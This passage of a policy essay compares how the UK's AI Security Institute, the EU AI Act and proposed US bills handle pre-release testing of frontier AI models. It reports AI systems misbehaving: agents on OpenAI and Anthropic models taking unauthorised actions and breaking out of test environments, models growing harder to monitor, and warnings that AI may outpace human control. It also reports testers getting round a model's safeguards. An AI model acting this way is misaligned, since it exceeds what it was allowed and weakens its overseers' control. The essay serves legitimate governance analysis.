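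Parliament has struggled to find out which companies cooperate. In January 2026, Narayan received a written question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

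Some of this secrecy is justified. The AI Security Institute (AISI) works on weapons and computer intrusion, and it says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. But a list of the companies that gave AISI a model before launch would do little to help an attacker. Refusing to publish one mainly protects the companies from embarrassment, and it removes one of the few pressures that a voluntary scheme could put on them.

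AISI has been slow to answer to Parliament in other ways. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in September that MPs had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. De Zoete gave evidence in October.

### From safety to security

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Sims reported in *Security Matters* magazine that the renamed institute was to work more closely with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. The government listed cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among its priorities.

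The institute's research changed less than its new name suggested. AISI had already been testing for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and had begun to consider criminal misuse. AISI also kept studying risks that do not depend on a hostile user. In his *Letter AI Security Institute* of 24 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. In 2026, AISI's website still included research on human influence and on how society can withstand the effects of AI.

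The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, objected to AISI's closer ties with defence. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned that such models carry serious risks in these settings, partly because they have security weaknesses of their own. Testers with defence contacts may be better at finding those weaknesses, but the government they work for may want to use the models.

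AISI's place in government has also changed. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham's government has abolished. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now covers science. Narayan works in both that department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

Officials from both departments appeared with de Zoete when he gave evidence in October, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Their presence does not establish which department is now responsible for AISI, and at the end of November the institute's website still placed it in the abolished department. For testing, AISI's working relationship with the prime minister may matter more than which department it formally belongs to.

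### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI used that relationship at the end of November. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, but raised the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

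Burnham read parts of the letter on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The directors' main conclusion was that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

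The prime minister's office published the letter that afternoon, and Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

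Burnham gave AISI a role in carrying this out. Before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency, the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. He also offered its expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations of their models. Companies can still decline the offer.

The letter shows that a testing institute can have influence without power over developers. AISI's directors gave the prime minister a technical warning, and he repeated it to Parliament and the public the next day. But the letter alone did not change his course. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote to him. The passages he read out were forecasts and judgements, which are weaker evidence than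 measurements from AISI's tests would be.

### Access by goodwill

The Commons committee called AISI's work invaluable but found that voluntary cooperation guarantees very little. Companies do not have to provide new models before release or disclose incidents. If AISI considers a model unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer decides. The committee wants statutory powers of access, and Narayan defended the voluntary system in August without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

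Fable 5 may be an example of such a disagreement. A member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model "regardless" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, because a narrower technique can still get around safeguards for particular requests. The decision to release was Anthropic's either way, but it is unclear from the member's account whether the company fixed the flaws before launch or judged the remaining risk acceptable.

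AISI responds to doubts about access by saying that companies benefit from its work. In its 2024 account, it argued that outside testers give developers a fuller picture of a model's abilities and safeguards than they may get on their own. It also said that the public has more reason to trust a tester with no stake in the product, and that state bodies can draw on national security expertise. A company that stopped cooperating would lose these benefits and might have to explain its decision.

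This reply is fairly convincing about the developers, as Anthropic's decision to share Mythos suggests. But the argument assumes that developers are free to decide. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Being useful to a company therefore does little to protect AISI's access when the company's own government objects.

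British researchers had anticipated the problem. In July, after American export controls cut off Anthropic's newest models, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* described how quickly a decision made abroad could affect the UK.

Dependence on goodwill could also make AISI reluctant to criticise. If it expects a company to withhold its next model after a harsh report, it may soften the report, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because they do not see the original findings. AISI's published work gives some reassurance. In summer 2026 it documented agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models taking unauthorised actions during cyber tests, an awkward finding for two of the companies whose cooperation it most needs.

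Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that AISI should reduce its dependence on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies to grow, set requirements for those that test AI in critical infrastructure, and develop Inspect into an industry standard. They think it could also research neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They argue that other countries may accept AISI as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers.

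If AISI lost early access, it could still test models after launch, as any customer can, and write good software for other testers. But it could no longer warn a developer about a flaw before the public had the model, and it might find it harder to recruit the researchers who come to the institute to work on unreleased systems.

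## The case for legal duties enforced by a regulator (European Union)

AISI can lose its early access whenever a company, or that company's government, withholds a model. The European Union has tried to depend less on goodwill by writing duties into law. Under its AI Act, a company that offers a very capable general-purpose model in the EU must assess the model's risks, reduce them and document how it did so. The European Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, can demand the documents, test the model and fine the company.

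Defenders of this approach argue that a developer should have to show that it looked for serious dangers in its model and dealt with them, because it knows more about the model than anyone else and profits from selling it. They say the developer's own assurance is not enough, because it has an interest in finding its model safe. A public authority must be able to check, and the developer must not be able to end the checks by refusing to cooperate.

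Common duties also protect careful companies from rivals that would stay out of a voluntary scheme, because the AI Act applies to both in all 27 member states. Article 1, as reproduced in the legal database AGORA, lists among the Act's purposes the smooth working of the EU's internal market and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

Developers also get a fixed procedure. When the Commission demands information or access to a model, it must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Before fining a company, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. By contrast, US officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5.

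### Duties without a licence

Under the EU's AI Act, developers test their models themselves or pay someone else to do it, and the regulator supervises. The Act does not require them to submit models for government review before launch, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. They also don't need a regulator's authorisation to release a model, unlike drug companies, which need it to sell a new medicine in the EU.

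Article 55 sets out the main duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models of all sizes to document their models and publish a summary of the training content.

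The Act exempts many open models from some of the paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Covering those models is an advantage over the American framework of August 2026, which leaves out open models.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The recent AI Omnibus, a law that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change these dates.

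### From the compute threshold to release

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this figure by multiplying the number of weights by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion weights would pass the threshold if trained on 4 trillion pieces of text (about 1.2 × 10^25 operations), but not if trained on 3 trillion (about 9 × 10^24).

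Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it. The Commission says in an FAQ that companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Companies plan their computing needs before a large training run, so the AI Office may learn of a model months before its launch, though the notice does not give it access to the model.

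A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users. A public threshold lets developers work out whether they are covered, which they cannot do with the NSA's classified benchmark. But it can miss small, specialised models, a limitation AISI acknowledged in its own use of training compute.

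The Act leaves most of the later timing open. The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills it in for the companies that signed:

| Stage | What the developer does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells the Commission that the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will |
| Framework | Settles how it will assess and limit severe risks | Within four weeks of notification |
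| Risk assessment | Tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | In full before release, with lighter tests during development |
| Model Report | Describes the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company first sends an interim report |
| Supervision | Updates the report and reports serious incidents | Generally every six months for its most capable models; between two and 15 days after learning of an incident |

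The risk assessment must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer works out how harm could occur, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If tests show that a model could guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's network, the developer has to add safeguards and reassess the risk. Signatories promise not to release a model until they judge its risks acceptable.

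Companies also write the criteria for that judgement themselves. The AI Office can object that a company's limits are too loose, but the company does not need the office's agreement before launch. The Code is meant to compensate by regulating how the company reaches its decision. Signatories must divide four responsibilities among their staff and management: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people responsible must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements make it harder for a company to leave the decision to a product manager under pressure to meet a launch date, but they do not guarantee a sound decision.

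The EU arrangement's main weakness as a system of pre-release testing is the timing of the Model Report. A company can send the report on launch day. If it uses the extra 15 business days, the public may have had the model for three weeks before the regulator sees the full account of its dangers. The EU has had to negotiate with OpenAI and Anthropic for earlier access to the newest models, The Decoder reported.

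### Who signed the Code and who refused

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the underlying duties apply to them either way.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Microsoft also signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, the most prominent company to refuse, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

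A company that refuses to sign the Code has to show the Commission that it meets its duties in other adequate ways. Meta, for instance, could use its own list of risks and its own testing schedule, but it would have to explain why these protect the public sufficiently. The Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. Christoph points out that they can also expect more requests for information than signatories, and more detailed ones.

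Meta's objection has some merit, because signing is not entirely voluntary if the Code asks for more than the law does and companies that refuse it face closer scrutiny. The Commission can reasonably answer that it receives less routine information from companies that don't sign, so it has to get that information another way. But it would be unfair to fine a company merely for departing from the Code if the company's own methods worked as well.

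### What the AI Office can demand

If a developer's Model Report shows a low score on a test of biological weapons knowledge, the Commission can demand the internal records behind that score under Article 91.

If the records are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and may demand access to the model, including its source code. In the example, the experts could question a version of the model without safeguards and compare the results with the developer's.

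Article 93 then allows the Commission to request that the developer comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request. But it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it first needs to be able to run a convincing test or find somebody who can. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, as it does in competition cases.

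Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out detailed rules for evaluations. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Testers' access can extend to the model's weights, the computers that run it and the ability to change its internal state during a conversation, and can match everything the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the company cannot learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

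On paper, this access is deeper than any described so far for CAISI or AISI. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially hinder the evaluation. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, or have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but has no veto.

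The same regulation gives the EU its closest equivalent to a power to stop a launch. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and these may include keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs evidence of a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. Skipping the required notification or risk assessment might give the Commission grounds to act. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim bans, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission could not create that power through an implementing rule.

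### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion.

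These are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Basing the limit on the preceding year's turnover also favours companies that grow fast. If a developer's sales rose from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the limit at the end of that year would still be €300 million.

A developer risks the same maximum fine if it refuses to provide information or access to its model, or if the information it supplies is wrong, incomplete or misleading. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for such refusals, but *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* on ai-act-law.eu puts them under the 3% maximum. If the penalty for refusal were lower, a company with a dangerous model might find it cheaper to refuse an evaluation than to fail one.

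The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation, such as a request for information, restarts that period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission could therefore still fine a company in the 2030s for misreporting a test in 2026.

### The first requests

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discussed a company's risk assessments with the company's staff. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, calls this approach "very cooperative". The office still describes the dialogues as its first choice and says it may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

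The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

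Many of the questions had little to do with testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission asked these developers how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she said some developers got no such request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

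The next requests concerned the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies had told the Commission about the break-ins before the public knew, according to officials in a report carried by Euronext. This was at the end of July, when the duty to report serious incidents already applied but the AI Office could not yet punish failures to report.

On 11 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that it was "high time" for the developers to get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It did so after deciding that the documents the two companies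 had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews.

That finding strongly supports the case for compulsion, because both companies cooperated and the regulator still did not learn what it wanted to know. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

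Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Any fine will probably take much longer. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Developers now replace their best models within months, so the Commission may fine a company over a model that few people still use. The fine could still influence how the company tests its next model.

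### Incidents during testing

The outcome of the proceedings may depend on whether the Act applies to the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

The doubt comes from the Act's exemption for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, the rules for general-purpose models should also not cover a model used only for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, so on this reading OpenAI and Anthropic did not break the Act, though they may have broken other laws.

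The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Another recital supports their view, since under it developers are expected to take measures over a model's entire lifecycle. Signatories to the Code also commit to assessing risks during development, although a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The exemption also does not release a company from its duties once it puts the model on the market.

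The outcome may therefore depend on which models were involved. The research exemption would be a weak defence for a company testing a model that it already sold in the EU, but the Commission would have a much harder case if the model was a prototype that the company never released.

If the exemption protects tests on unreleased models, any developer could run a dangerous system internally for months, and the AI Office could do little until the company decided to sell it. The summer's incidents showed that a model can harm outsiders before it is released.

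### Whether the AI Office can check

Critics of the EU's arrangement often accept its aims but doubt that the AI Office has enough people to carry them out. In 2025 the office had a little over 125 staff, but that total covered all its work, including promoting AI in European industry. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the unit overseeing models with systemic risk was small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even smaller. He cited the think tank Pour Demain, which wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AISI already has more than 100 technical staff.

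The office must now also supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those within the largest online platforms and search engines. It will need time to read the answers from more than 30 companies to the August requests, and each may lead to further questions.

A related criticism is that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, three groups that work on AI policy and safety, argued this in an open letter to the EU's leaders, with support from two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including how much computing power they used and what their tests found. Without that capacity, a developer that tests its model thoroughly and reports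 the problems may attract more attention from the regulator than one that tests lightly and finds nothing.

The Commission replies in its FAQ that the AI Office has set up the "structures and competencies" it needs to use its powers. The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who also advise national authorities, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. A formal warning from the panel about a model needs the support of at least a simple majority, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, and the Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. The AI Office has also named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. His work includes model testing.

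A secure channel for whistleblowers partly answers the complaint about self-declaration. An employee who knows that the company left a bad result out of its Model Report can tell the AI Office, which can then request the relevant documents. Good tips may allow a small office to achieve more than a large one without them.

The Commission's reply is more convincing about paperwork than about testing. Its staff sent dozens of requests within a month of getting their powers and recognised that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first answers were inadequate. But the Commission has not announced any model evaluations under Article 92, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could make good use of access to a model's weights.

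Some of the Commission's methods are still at an early stage. On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, which give outside testers access similar to an employee's. The AI Office wants advice on who is qualified to do this work, what they should see, how long they should stay and what they may publish. Few people have done such work, so asking for advice is sensible. However, the Commission obtained the legal right to this access before it had settled how to use it.

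## Whether testing should be compulsory

The European Commission can order a developer to let it examine a model, while AISI and CAISI have to ask. When people argue about whether testing should be compulsory, they may have any of four legal rules in mind:

- A duty to test obliges a developer to examine its own model for dangers, or to pay someone else to do so.
- A duty to give access obliges a developer to let outsiders, such as government staff, examine the model.
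- A duty to wait keeps a model off the market until testers finish, a set period passes or an official approves the release.
- A power to forbid lets an official block a release or take a model off the market.

A country can adopt one of these rules without the others, so an argument against one often does not apply to the rest. In many places, a restaurant owner must keep the fridges cold and let a food inspector in, but can open before the inspector's first visit. The inspector can still close the kitchen later if it is filthy. An AI law could likewise give testers a right to examine every model without making developers wait for the result before release.

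### The case for compulsion

Any party to a voluntary arrangement can end it. AISI lost access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models for 17 days in September 2026 because of a White House request, and neither company broke British law. A legal duty to give access would have given the companies a stronger reason to comply. AISI might still not have got the models, since the companies would have had to choose between British law and a request from their own government.

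Under voluntary testing, testers also cannot make a developer act on what they find. A legal duty to give access would not change that, because the developer could still release a model the day after AISI found a serious flaw in it. Only a legal duty to delay the release, or a government power to block it, would prevent this, although publishing the finding might shame the company into waiting.

Some developers may not take part in a voluntary scheme at all. Those that expect their models to do badly have the most reason to stay away, so good results from the companies that volunteer are weak evidence about the rest. In September 2026, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and argued that Congress had to require them of all companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress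 Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

Some people in the industry also want governments to step in. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that his contacts with the leading AI companies had convinced him of the need to intervene, according to the transcript Byrne published. "Even they are becoming worried," he said. A company can want more testing and still refuse to delay its own model while a rival launches.

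### The case against compulsion

Critics fear that developers will release models later in countries with strict rules, or not at all. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, and points out that delays can harm security as well as business. In October, for example, someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Defenders without the best models may find such flaws later than attackers do.

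These figures are weak evidence against compulsory testing. Britain had no law requiring it, so something else must explain the British delays, such as data protection rules or the companies' own commercial plans. The extra four percentage points in the EU better reflect the effect of European rules, but the AI Act is only one of those rules. The figures also count short delays together with models that were never released, although a missing model matters far more to users than a short delay.

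Another objection is that the tests are not good enough to write into law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A legislature that imposed these requirements now would have to choose between vague duties and detailed rules based on today's tests, which could soon be out of date.

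Poor tests do the most damage when an official uses them to forbid a release. Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 500 models, it would flag eight of the ten dangerous ones and 49 of the 490 safe ones. An official who blocked every flagged model would be wrong about six times out of seven. Any imperfect test for a rare danger has this problem. Requiring developers to give access for testing carries much less risk, because a false alarm leads to further tests rather than a ban.

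Lawmakers can reduce the risk of outdated rules by leaving the details to a regulator. The EU's AI Act does this by requiring up-to-date methods without naming them. But the more freely a regulator can change the tests, the less a developer knows about what its next model must pass. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey prefers to start with disclosure, which he argues suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

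Compulsory testing may also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. They may lobby for rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In 2024, a House of Lords committee told the government to guard against such "regulatory capture", including at AISI, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The committee warned that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. Yet it also supported mandatory safety tests, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. It evidently thought that good safeguards could deal with the problem.

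The usual way to protect small developers from the burden of compulsory testing is to exempt them. The version of the American FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 required audits only for companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. An audit costing $10 million would add 1% to that spending, which such companies could probably afford. A supporter quoted by the Office of Representative Obernolte said this approach would let smaller innovators build new technologies instead of dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape". However, a company that built a dangerous model cheaply would also be exempt.

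### Britain's unfinished plans

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, Keir Starmer's government said it would seek to introduce appropriate legislation. It never introduced such a bill, and Burnham inherited a testing institute without legal powers.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the question in September 2026. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) has a chapter on problems with existing protections, which discusses testing by regulators before AI systems reach the market. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain.

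Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was reluctant to legislate. He said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

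John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan overstated the law. Training a model on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the owners of the material usually have to sue. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training in its case against Stability AI, a developer of image-generating models, after accepting that there was no evidence of the training taking place in the UK. Most of the models that AISI wants to test come from other countries, so Narayan's argument does not address the main problem.

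### The clause in the cyber bill

Later in October, the government proposed legal powers over AI developers in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect the computer systems behind essential services. According to Smith, the new clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. Companies that did not comply could face sanctions.

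The clause would reach foreign developers through their British customers. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model and its developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier. This could apply even to a system built on an open model. The clause partly solves the problem that most developers are beyond Britain's reach, because a foreign company that wants to sell to British power stations would risk losing those sales by not complying. But a developer could instead refuse to sell to power stations, whose operators might then have to defend them with weaker tools.

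Smith objects to the procedure as well as the powers. The government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. Her complaint is reasonable even if the clause is a good one, because MPs and peers had little time to ask what would trigger an inspection or how the government would use its wide discretion.

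The clause had not settled the matter by 18 November. *Guardrails for growth*, published that day by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and still listed statutory access to models among the missing powers.

### What the Commons committee found missing

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, three of which correspond closely to the legal rules set out above. The government has no statutory power to get access to models, developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, and ministers have no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

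Making access compulsory would give AISI a legal right to what it now gets by agreement. Requiring developers to produce evidence before release would change more, because it would place the burden of proof on them. At present, AISI has to find a danger and persuade the company that it matters. If evidence were required, the company would have to show what it had tested and why the results justified a release, even if AISI had no time to examine the model.

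A power to halt deployment would be hard to use unless someone had decided how much risk is acceptable. The committee also counts the lack of thresholds for acceptable risk as a gap, and believes the government must set them, since it is accountable to Parliament. Suppose AISI found that a model gave a novice some useful help with a biological weapon. Scientists could estimate how much it helped, but a minister would have to decide whether that was too much, given that the model also helped thousands of medical researchers.

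The committee treats irreversible releases separately. A power to halt deployment would come too late once people had copied an open model, so a duty to wait before release makes the most sense for the most capable open models.

It also found too few controls on how companies train, contain and use their models before release. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 happened during tests, so requiring companies to let the state test each model just before launch might not have prevented them.

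The committee answers the economic objection by arguing that people will not adopt AI if they do not trust it. This is plausible after a summer of alarming incidents, but it has not been demonstrated. The committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Those estimates measure the gains from using AI and do not show that compulsory tests would increase its use.

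Besides testing, the committee recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A convention would ease the fear that developers will go elsewhere, because they would face similar rules in many countries. Burnham has so far concentrated on the international side, presenting his four principles of 30 November as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails".

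### Three bills in Congress

In the United States, Congress has moved towards compulsory testing, while the president's executive order rules out mandatory licensing. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

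The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version in the House of Representatives in July. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any substantial later modification, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). This threshold is ten times the EU's. A model with 500 billion weights would need about 33 trillion pieces of training text to reach 10^26 operations.

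The July version would require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. They would report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to a press release republished by Capitol Releases. An annual audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but several new models may come out between audits.

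Trahan's revised bill still relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. The bill originally appealed to industry partly because it promised uniform rules, and Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter, praised the July version for avoiding different rules in all fifty states. The revised version would let states set stricter rules.

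The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for the testing. Schiff introduced it in the Senate on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The administration would dispute that, since it insists that its tests are voluntary. However, a company in OpenAI's position in June might have preferred a written procedure to a phone call.

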